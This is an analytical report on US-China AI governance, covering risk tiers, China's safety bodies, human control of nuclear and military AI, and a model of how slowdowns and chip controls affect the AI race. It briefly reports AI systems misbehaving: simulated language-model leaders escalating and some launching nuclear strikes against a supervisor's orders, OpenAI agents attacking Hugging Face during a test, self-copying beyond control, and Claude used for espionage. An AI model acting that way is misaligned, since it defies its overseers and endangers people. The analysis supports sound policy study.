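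Policy scholars at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy connect these dangers to relations with Washington. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian warns that a government may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack. If an AI agent from one country damaged a hospital network in the other during a crisis, the victim would have to decide quickly whether the other government had ordered it, and information from that government could prevent retaliation. Officials in Beijing could find this argument persuasive without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

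Sun Chenghao, in the same collection, wants the two countries to develop a system for sorting AI risks into tiers. He hopes they will come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. He lists loss of control, models that people cannot explain, biological misuse and terrorism among their shared problems. Tsinghua CISS suggests that the official dialogue use a simpler division into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and wider effects on society.

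A tiered system would add duties as the danger grows, whereas the scientists' red lines forbid some things outright, such as an AI system that copies itself without permission. A developer might have to test a weak model itself, let outsiders test a stronger one, and restrict access to one that could help someone make a pathogen. The two governments could agree on such duties before any company came close to a red line. But each could place its own companies' models in a low tier unless they also agreed on how to test them.

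*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that a Chinese standards framework already has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. South Korea uses roughly the same figure as a reference point. Counting operations is easier than measuring danger, but a company with better methods could train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

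### How far the two countries agree on paper

Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The study by Siddiqui and colleagues tests the claim of broad agreement against government and company documents.

The study covers 44 documents collected in April 2024, mostly from 2023 or later. They include regulations, technical standards, company white papers, the papers that companies publish with new models, and two widely discussed but unofficial proposals for a Chinese AI law. The study leaves out international declarations because its purpose was to find out what each side tells its own people. This makes it more useful than a comparison of diplomatic statements, in which both sides have reasons to sound cooperative.

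Bilingual researchers read each document line by line and labelled the passages that discussed a particular risk or way of governing AI. They adapted their categories from AGORA, a catalogue of AI policies. Two of them then separately graded the agreement between the countries as strong, moderate or weak, and settled differences in their grades through discussion.

The researchers found at least moderate agreement on every major risk they tracked except privacy, where agreement was weak. Agreement was strong on the need to give users enough information about AI systems, and substantial on the reliability of AI, on involving many kinds of organisation in its governance, and on using AI to improve safety.

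The study has some limitations. It contained about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, though the number of relevant passages was fairly even. The American company documents came only from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers did not calculate how often different people would give a passage the same label, so another team might have graded some categories differently. One of the two lead researchers worked for the Safe AI Forum, which helps to organise the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The forum has an interest in finding subjects for dialogue, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

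The American half of the comparison is also weaker now. Many of the relevant passages came from Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump cancelled in 2025, as the study warns. Similarities between the two countries' policies that depend on that order are now of little use to negotiators.

Even an up-to-date comparison would not settle Tse's point about priorities, because two governments could list the same six risks and rank them in opposite orders. Both might mention AI-generated falsehoods, but Chen fears attacks on Party rule, while an American regulator may be thinking of fraud. The documents also cannot show what either government would give up to reduce a danger. Rules and institutions that require sacrifices at home are better evidence.

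### Safety rules and testing inside China

In February 2025, China created the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association brings together universities, government-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

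Singer and colleagues, who studied the association for the Carnegie Endowment, found that it mainly represented China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to have a structure for independent testing of advanced models. They thought the government probably supported it largely because China wanted to take part in international discussions. But they also thought a speech by Xi Jinping suggested that the association might be influencing the leadership.

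Their doubts were reasonable, but they published them only four months after the association's launch. By September 2026, CNA was describing a Chinese system of duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. The state could therefore develop safety rules at home even if the association remained mostly diplomatic. Experts like Xue may also have more influence through their existing government connections than through a new organisation.

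The most detailed statement of Chinese technical thinking is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the September 2024 version was a nonbinding "toolbox" to prepare for later rules. The second version, from September 2025, covers the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the possibility of AI copying itself beyond human control. The Carnegie Endowment considers it a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks.

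The second version also warns that open models make misuse easier, but releasing them has served Chinese companies well. Zhou notes that the makers of three leading Chinese models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, all publish the files needed to run them. Once someone has downloaded the files, neither the company nor Beijing can take them back. Meta, an American company, also released an open model in August 2026, so restrictions in China alone would not solve the problem. Still, asking Chinese companies to withhold their most dangerous models would be much stronger evidence of Beijing's concern than another warning in a framework.

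China Daily reports that 17 Chinese companies have made voluntary commitments through an industry alliance. Zhipu also joined the international company pledges at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, although the Chinese government did not join the governments' statement there. Voluntary pledges can establish good habits, but they are weakest when a company is competing to release a model and has the most reason to cut testing short.

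There is more evidence that Chinese institutes test AI models for safety than that these tests work. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 language models for seven kinds of serious risk. Singer and colleagues report that Chinese institutes check both whether models give advice on making dangerous chemicals and whether their answers harm the country's image. They found the nature and quality of some of this work unclear. An American negotiator would therefore need to ask what a Chinese "safety test" had measured before being reassured by a good result.

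It is also unclear how reliably either government would learn about a serious failure. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents before the governments could notify each other. He thinks they would also need technical staff for this. Without a firm requirement to report, a company whose model escaped its control would have good reasons to stay silent, since a report could invite an investigation and help its competitors.

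## Limits on military AI and on AI in nuclear command

The two governments have made one shared statement about a specific AI danger, the risk that a machine might start a nuclear war. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's foreign ministry published almost the same sentence. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

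BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that it was unclear at the time whether the agreement would lead to anything further. The official AI talks in Geneva that May had probably not covered nuclear decisions, and the separate nuclear talks had stalled. Biden had only two months left in office.

### What the Lima statement covers

The pledge is a sentence in each government's own account of the meeting. Neither account defines "human control" or proposes a way to check it.

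Beijing published two accounts of the Lima meeting. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), kept the nuclear sentence but left out what the presidents had said about the risks of AI systems and about military AI. A few hours later, the ministry restored both points in a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), including the need for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. Beijing therefore accepted all of the American wording but gave the nuclear sentence more prominence.

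The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out the earlier steps, in which sensors detect an attack, software and officers interpret the data, and someone presents the options to a leader. It also leaves out how the order reaches the launch crews. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond, and an AI system that combines satellite and radar data reports an attack with 95 per cent confidence. If the president orders retaliation, a human has made the decision, but mostly on the basis of the system's assessment.

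Qi Haotian, who teaches international studies at Peking University, considers this the harder problem. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi writes that AI enters strategic command at many points in a large system of people and machines, so asking who controls "the button" is not enough.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which would use AI to analyse incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. One of the strategy's five priorities is to connect nuclear command to the same system. An American president could follow that strategy and still keep the Lima pledge to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

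There is some evidence that AI models can give dangerous advice in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz summarise an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models play national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In similar tests of twelve newer models, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These were games, and companies have since replaced the models, so the results are weak evidence of how a purpose-built military system would behave among trained officers. But they suggest that a promise covering only the final decision would not address the serious risk of dangerous advice from AI.

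### Why the pledge cost Beijing little

Jiang Tianjiao writes in his brief for APLN that the purpose of human control is to prevent "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, so that national leaders keep absolute control of nuclear weapons. The Communist Party would want that whatever the United States did. It has always insisted on commanding the army, and a machine that could launch missiles by itself would threaten that command as much as a disobedient general would.

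China's nuclear posture also made the promise easy to make. A country that stores most of its warheads away from its missiles, and plans to use them only after an attack, has little need for a system that can fire within minutes. The pledge does not limit any weapon, and it let Beijing agree to something while avoiding the nuclear talks Washington wanted. But Washington conceded no more than Beijing did, since American presidents are just as unwilling to give up their authority over nuclear use.

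The pledge does not yet restrict Chinese planners, but it could begin to if China adopts a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack, as the Pentagon believes it intends to. Chinese leaders might then have only minutes to decide, and planners would have to choose between automating more of the process and accepting that they might lose missiles while waiting for a human decision.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

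In 2026, Jiang was still asking for the two leaders to reaffirm the Lima principle. They may have gone further when Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the evidence comes mainly from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said in a television interview the next day that the two had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip.

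The Chinese version is more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. His remark does not mention weapons. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* reports that Xi had used much the same phrase at the White House on 24 September about the development of AI as a whole. The Greek news site Newsbomb pointed out that the declaration Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen does not mention AI.

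Xi may have agreed in private to what Bessent described, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a military commitment. Beijing itself published the 2024 Lima pledge on nuclear weapons within hours, so a similar Chinese statement about military operations would be the best confirmation of Bessent's account. The Lima pledge does not appear in Bessent's words or Xi's, although a nuclear strike would count as a major military operation.

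Bessent's version is wider than the Lima pledge because it covers conventional war. It may also be weaker, since an officer who switches on a system and watches it choose targets is "involved" without necessarily being in control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations are "major" and what a human must do in each.

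### Jiang's proposals

Jiang wants officials to resume talks on strategic stability, compare what each side means by "human control", and identify situations in which humans might lose control. He also proposes several more specific commitments in the APLN brief.

The most ambitious proposal is a promise not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command networks, including through cyberattacks and "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the information that a system learns from or relies on. China would probably gain more from this than the United States. Its strategists worry about an American approach called "left of launch", which means disabling an enemy's missiles before they are launched, for example by cutting them off from their commanders. Such an attack is most dangerous for a country with a small arsenal.

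Washington would gain as well, since an American president also needs to trust the warning systems. In Lima, Biden told Xi he was deeply concerned about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. Xi replied that there was no evidence for such claims. Each government already accuses the other of the kind of conduct the promise would restrict.

Compliance would be very hard to verify. A victim may not notice an intrusion for years, and code planted for spying can look much like code planted for sabotage. Jiang also recognises that nuclear command relies on many scattered systems, some of which have civilian uses. China's national time service may be one such system, since banks and power grids need accurate time and military networks may use the same signals. China's Ministry of State Security claims that the American National Security Agency has been attacking the service since 2022.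 To put such a system off limits, China might have to reveal that its nuclear forces depend on it, which would show attackers what to target. A promise to stay out of nuclear command, without a list of protected systems, would avoid this problem but leave more room for dispute.

Jiang also wants to ban unmanned platforms from carrying nuclear weapons. He proposes that China and the United States first promise not to deploy nuclear-armed ones in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then consult other countries on a global ban and eventually a treaty. Each side would give up a future option rather than much of its present force. The regional stage might suit China better, because it would least like to meet nuclear-armed American drones in these waters. But it would also restrict China near its own coast, where it might want to put nuclear weapons on unmanned vessels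 that American forces could not easily find.

Negotiators would need to define "unmanned platform" carefully, since a ballistic missile has no crew either. A cruise missile that can circle while it looks for a target is hard to distinguish from a drone that flies into its target. Jiang's final treaty would cover "autonomous delivery vehicles", which might exempt ordinary missiles, but the parties would still have to agree how much a weapon may decide for itself before it counts as autonomous.

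This ban would be easier to check than the promise on cyberattacks, because a warhead is a physical object. Fujimoto and Benz recall that the INF Treaty prohibited only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, so inspectors used a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. A similar device might show whether a drone in port was carrying a nuclear weapon, but an inspector would need to get close to the drone. No satellite could show what an underwater drone was carrying at sea, so without inspections each side would mostly have to trust the other.

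Jiang suggests handling accidents through procedures modelled on those of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, and setting up new hotlines for extreme emergencies such as a nuclear strike or an attack that paralyses communications. If an American unmanned vessel rammed a Chinese patrol ship, experts from both countries could establish whether the cause was a software fault, a jammed signal or an order. Neither country would give up a weapon, but each might have to disclose how its equipment works. The country where an air crash happens normally leads the investigation. That rule would be hard to apply in the South China Sea, where governments disagree about which waters belong to whom.

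Qi would limit a crisis line to helping the two sides find out whether an AI-related anomaly is real or faked, and whether it is local or spreading, leaving blame for later. The caller would give the time, the sector affected, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the problem. A short report like this is more likely to work in the first hour of a crisis than a joint investigation, and it discloses less. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, in addition to the channel for AI incidents. Each side would find it hard to check whether the other's answers were true, though it could easily tell whether the other had answered.

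Jiang's least demanding proposal is for each country to review the safety of its own nuclear systems. He mentions kill switches, tests of AI weapons, and parallel systems that keep working if one part fails. A government can do all this without an agreement and would benefit even if its rival did nothing. The rival would see none of it unless the two countries exchanged methods, which Jiang recommends only for measures "that can be openly discussed". That limit makes the proposal acceptable to a secretive military but less reassuring to other countries.

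Jiang thinks Pakistan and India may face a greater risk of losing control, so he also proposes that China train Pakistan, and the United States train India, to prevent a nuclear crisis caused by AI. He suggests films on the subject as well. He admits that his measures would fall far short of "credible and verifiable assurances".

### No first use and the pressure of time

According to Jiang, some Chinese experts argue that a no-first-use policy addresses the cause of the danger. A country that may use nuclear weapons first, or launch them as soon as it detects an attack, needs to collect data, interpret it and send orders within minutes, which makes faster software attractive. A country that only retaliates can wait until it has confirmed that nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory. It can use a simpler command system and give people time to correct a false alarm.

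The argument depends on the country still being able to retaliate after being hit, a condition that Jiang includes. Qi explains how AI might undermine that ability. If better sensors and software helped the stronger side find the weaker side's missiles, the weaker side might think it had to launch them before they were destroyed. Its leaders would then be under pressure to act quickly, whatever they had promised.

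China could adopt early warning counterstrike without formally abandoning its no-first-use pledge, because it would be responding to an attack already under way. But its leaders would have to decide before the first explosion whether to launch. If China is making that shift, the pledge has not been enough to free its commanders from time pressure.

An American pledge would help China only if Chinese planners believed it. The analysts who cite American withdrawals from treaties would have good reason to doubt a promise that a president could cancel in a speech. The pledge would also do little to relieve the pressure on Washington to decide quickly, since American commanders would still have to watch for a Russian attack. The experts Jiang cites are right that slower decisions are safer, but hardened command posts and missiles that can survive an attack would probably do more to slow decisions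 than a declaration would.

### The vote on AI in nuclear command

The UN General Assembly asked for a stronger promise than the one in Lima. On 1 December 2025 it passed Mexico's resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system, including the parts that use AI. That would cover sensors, software and the links to launch crews as well as the final decision.

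The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it. China abstained, along with India and Pakistan, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. A month earlier the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the text by 115 votes to 8, again with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

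The table compares the three versions of human control.

| Version | What people must control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The whole nuclear command system, including its AI | Voted against | Abstained |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, as Bessent describes it | Any major military operation | Says it agreed | Has published only a general remark by Xi |

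China abstained on the resolution, while the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states voted against it. This is consistent with its record on the test ban, when it cared about how it looked to countries without nuclear weapons. Beijing avoided opposing the 118 governments that supported the resolution, but did not endorse their demand. A vote in favour would have created no legal duty, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states. Beijing may still have worried that other countries would cite the resolution against it while it was building its early warning network.

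The American vote is harder to reconcile with the Lima pledge, because Washington rejected a text that extended a principle it had accepted a year earlier under Biden. The United States and Russia also opposed a second resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. If caution about UN texts suggests that a government wants to keep its options open, this case offers more evidence of that for Washington than for Beijing.

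The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes a divide between countries that have nuclear weapons and those that don't. The voting mostly supports this, and also suggests that China and the United States would find it easier to build on the Lima wording between themselves than to accept the wording most other countries prefer.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

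Limits on AI in conventional weapons would affect both armed forces much more, because both already use it there. Qi writes that they have built AI widely into weapons and support systems, and that neither is likely to make concessions on its own initiative. Qi also warns that both countries could "win the race but lose security". Beijing says it does not want an AI arms race, but the PLA is supposed to be "basically modernized" by 2035, and Xi has repeatedly told it to speed up "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into military forces.

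China and the United States have similar stated positions on military AI. China calls for military AI that is "safe, reliable, controllable, and under human control", in Qi's summary, and wants broadly accepted rules under the United Nations. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Washington also has its own Political Declaration on responsible military AI. Each government thus prefers rules it wrote or a forum where it expects support, an obstacle familiar from nuclear arms control.

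These phrases leave a lot open. In a hypothetical case, an officer sends a drone to spend two hours searching an area of sea fifty kilometres wide for a certain class of warship and to attack the first one it recognises. The officer can call it back unless the enemy jams the radio link.

Bessent's condition seems to allow this drone, since a human launched the operation. Under the American directive, approval would depend on whether senior reviewers thought that choosing the area, the time and the class of ship was enough human judgement. Under the Chinese wording, the drone is controllable while the link works, but perhaps not after it fails. Engineers could program the drone to return home whenever it loses contact, which would satisfy a stricter reading of human control but make it much less useful against an enemy that jams radio signals. Both militaries have to expect jamming in a war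 over Taiwan.

A rival could not see how engineers had programmed a drone. Two drones of the same model could follow different rules, and a technician could change those rules shortly before launch. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. AI has nothing comparable yet, and attempts to infer a model's behaviour from its internal workings do not produce evidence that all experts would accept. A limit on where armed drones may operate, or on how many a ship may carry, would therefore be easier to monitor than a limit on their autonomy.

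Qi would accept a modest start in which both governments support the principle that militaries should use AI-enabled weapons only under certain conditions and in certain ways. He concedes that this principle would lack full benchmarks for putting it into practice. It would not restrict either military until someone specified the conditions.

### Ambiguity by design or by necessity

China could be accused of deliberate ambiguity. Beijing endorses human control when the wording is general or concerns a decision it would never give to a machine, but abstains when the wording would cover systems it is building, as it did on the UN resolution. This lets Chinese diplomats present their country as responsible while the PLA continues to develop military AI.

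The Chinese explanation is that the technology and the politics are not ready for precise limits. Qi says that AI is spread through complicated systems in ways that make a simple rule hard to write, and that China wants to balance development and security. Jiang adds that Beijing sees the unilateralism of specific countries, rather than the technology itself, as the main threat. A Chinese planner who expects the United States to keep its lead in military AI has reason to reject a definition that might rule out the cheap autonomous weapons China could use to offset that lead.

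These explanations are compatible, because a government can find a term hard to define and also benefit from leaving it undefined. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" gives American commanders similar freedom, but the Pentagon has published a procedure for deciding what is appropriate, although the officials who apply it work for the same military that is seeking the weapons.

Jiang's proposal that the two sides compare their definitions of "human control" would test both governments with little risk, especially if they began with nuclear command. Chinese officials could list the steps that a person must perform between the first warning and a launch, without revealing where any missile is. If they only repeated the Lima sentence, the charge of calculated ambiguity would be more convincing. In return, American officials would have to explain which decisions people will still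 make once the Pentagon has connected nuclear command to its wider AI network.

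## Limits on frontier AI development and the dispute over chips

A cap on training runs, or a pause in them, would restrict both countries' AI development, which a promise of human control over weapons does not. The country that is behind would find either limit hardest to accept, because it would have to stop before catching up, and its rival could keep using its better models while the limit lasted. China is behind in frontier AI, but estimates of the gap vary, and many come from Americans with a stake in the answer.

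### How far behind China is

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They work for MIRI, which wants both countries to stop. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the American blog Astral Codex Ten, puts total American compute at ten times China's and estimates that this gives the United States a lead of one to two years.

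Chinese models seem to be closer to the best American ones than their compute would suggest. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in model intelligence. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap further, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Six months to two years is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag, and the lower end looks more likely.

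Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies get round the export controls and copy American models through "distillation", training one model on the outputs of another. According to The Decoder, Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories use thousands of fake accounts to do this. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial reason to stress copying. It also grants that China has world-class engineers, who may simply have learned to do more with fewer chips.

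The gap in compute is much wider. If the tenfold estimate is right, the United States has about 91 per cent of the two countries' combined total and China 9 per cent. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will reach 4 per cent of the aggregate compute of the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, this comparison between manufacturers is better evidence of how little compute China could make for itself than of how much it has.

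Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

### A simple model of the gap

Suppose the follower is L months behind and keeps its normal pace, while the leader slows to a fraction r of that pace. After t months the gap is

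L − (1 − r)t

and it closes after L / (1 − r) months. If China is 7 months behind and the United States slows to half speed, China catches up in 14 months. With a lag of 6 months it would take 12, and with a lag of two years it would take 48. If both countries stop, the gap stays at 7 months for as long as the stop lasts.

The table applies different rules for 14 months, starting from a Chinese lag of 7. A pace of 1 means normal progress.

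| Rule | US pace | Chinese pace | Gap after 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Only the United States slows down | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both slow down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Ceiling at the level of today's best American models | 0 | 1 until it reaches the ceiling | 0 |
| Chip restrictions slow China, with no other limit | 1 | 0.5 | 14 |
| The United States slows down and chip restrictions slow China | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
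| Both promise to stop, but China continues in secret | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

An equal slowdown, or a halt that both sides observe, favours the United States because it keeps its lead without having to defend it. China would do best under a ceiling at the current American level, which would let it catch up while the United States waited. An equal limit on warheads similarly leaves the side with fewer warheads room to build.

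A leader that slows down alone can delay its own progress by at most 7 months before a follower 7 months behind draws level, however it spreads the slowdown. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for much longer. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, and he wants to gain that time without giving up the American lead.

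To gain one year, the United States would have to develop AI at half speed for two years. It would stay level or ahead only if China's average pace over those two years were below about 80 per cent of normal. To gain two years, it would have to go at half speed for four years, with China held below about 65 per cent of its normal pace. Either China would have to agree to slow down, or American chip restrictions would have to slow it.

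It is uncertain how much the restrictions slow China. Washington has limited chip sales to China since October 2022, but Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. Compute may matter more as training runs grow, or Chinese companies may keep finding ways around the shortage.

An American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies if they rely on copying American models. Suppose half of China's progress depends on copying and slows in step with American progress. If the United States then moved at half speed, China would move at three-quarters speed and need 28 months to catch up, instead of the 14 it would need at full speed. Americans who say that China depends on distillation therefore have less reason to fear that it would overtake the United States during a pause.

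The model also assumes steady progress, but recursive self-improvement could accelerate it. Suppose AI doubles a developer's pace once it reaches a level that American companies will reach in 3 months and Chinese companies in 10. Chinese companies would still reach each level 7 months after American ones, but by month 10 the American lead would equal 14 months of progress at the old pace. A joint stop at that point would lock in a gap twice as large as today's.

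A Chinese strategist who expected this would have a reason to accept limits early, because later limits would preserve a larger American lead. A strategist who saw self-improvement as ordinary engineering, as some Chinese companies seem to, would prefer to keep developing AI.

Rules that bind only one side also become more dangerous. If the United States kept its companies from using AI to double their pace, and China did not, China would reach the same level in month 10 and catch up by month 17. Amodei now wants American legislation to include a speed limit on this kind of self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). On these assumptions, a limit in American law alone would be safe for the United States for less than a year and a half.

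### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres.

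The Chinese replies concentrated on that last request. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports. Global Times said the real aim was to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

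Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, was milder, warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and calling for everyone to work together. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry took the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

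Global Times also interviewed three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said Amodei admits that he will eventually need China's cooperation but openly seeks to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics and AI in Shenzhen, made the more general criticism that describing AI as decisive for a country's safety and for humanity's future turns the firms that build it from normal technology businesses into "strategic infrastructure".

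Xiang's complaint is partly fair. Amodei's plan requires that China get no closer to the United States than it is now, and its first two steps depend little on Chinese consent. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in the Indian Express, summarises his condition as a slowdown that must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. But he has a reason for this condition that is unrelated to hegemony. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei himself says the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down alone.

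These critics neither ruled out nor proposed a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. They objected so strongly to the chip demands that it is hard to tell what they would have said about a slowdown alone.

A July 2026 letter from AI company employees might have given a clearer answer, but Beijing appears not to have responded publicly. The American commentary *America First* is sympathetic to the letter's signatories. It favours building the tools for a global slowdown in advance, but does not support an immediate one. It also considers a treaty between Washington and Beijing alone, because multilateral bodies such as the World Trade Organization work so poorly.

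The American government also rejected the proposal from Amodei that Chinese officials were attacking. President Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Two months later, Washington restricted remote access to data centres, which was one of Amodei's requests, but its measures on how fast American companies develop AI remain voluntary. To Beijing, the United States must seem to have adopted only the part of the plan that holds China back.

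### The same suspicion in Washington

Some Americans suspect China of the same trick. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, claim that China strongly favours international arms control on AI because it intends to cheat and knows that it is behind, so "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up" works to its advantage. Their article comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control.

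Their main argument is that American courts would enforce an agreement against American companies, whereas the Communist Party could tell Chinese companies to ignore it. They compare this with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also think verification would be close to impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign.

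If both sides obey a rule, the two suspicions cannot both be right about it. If both countries stopped and kept to the agreement, China would remain 7 months behind, as Chinese critics fear. China would gain from an equal slowdown only by breaking the rules, so Dodge and Hochberg's second reason depends on their first. But China could catch up without cheating if only the United States slowed down, or if the agreement set a ceiling at the American level, so American negotiators do have to examine how a proposal works.

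Cheating would matter less if the other side discovered it quickly. If China secretly continued at full speed during a joint stop and the United States found out after 3 months, the US lead would have shrunk from 7 months to 4. If the United States took 7 months to find out, it would have lost its lead.

China has the same problem with the United States. A country with ten times the compute can hide a training run more easily, because a run that used a tenth of China's chips would use only a hundredth of America's. Dodge and Hochberg are right that independent courts and a free press make secret work riskier for American companies, but courts and the press would offer less protection against a classified government programme.

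The evidence that Beijing wants AI arms control to slow others down is also thin. Chinese experts have mostly proposed better communication, shared testing and bans on particular uses, which would hardly slow American companies. If Beijing wanted to slow others down, it could have used Amodei's essay to encourage the American campaign for a slowdown, but state media attacked the essay. Although this is an imperfect test because the essay's chip demands may also explain the attacks, they fit poorly with a plan to exploit American caution.

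As some evidence of Chinese conduct, Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. About four of the intrusions succeeded. The campaign gives Americans good reason to be wary of sharing their most capable models. It is weaker evidence of whether China would keep an agreement, because no agreement prohibited the campaign. Dodge and Hochberg also acknowledge that Claude largely wrote the part of their article that describes it.

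Their alternative is for the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, tools and talent. In the model, this widens the gap between the two countries but does not reduce the danger that a system in either one escapes control. It also gives Beijing more evidence for its suspicion.

### Chips as a grievance

China complained about the controls long before Amodei's essay. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that in June 2026, when Washington was closing what it called loopholes, commerce ministry spokeswoman He Yongqian accused it of repeatedly abusing export controls under the pretext of national security.

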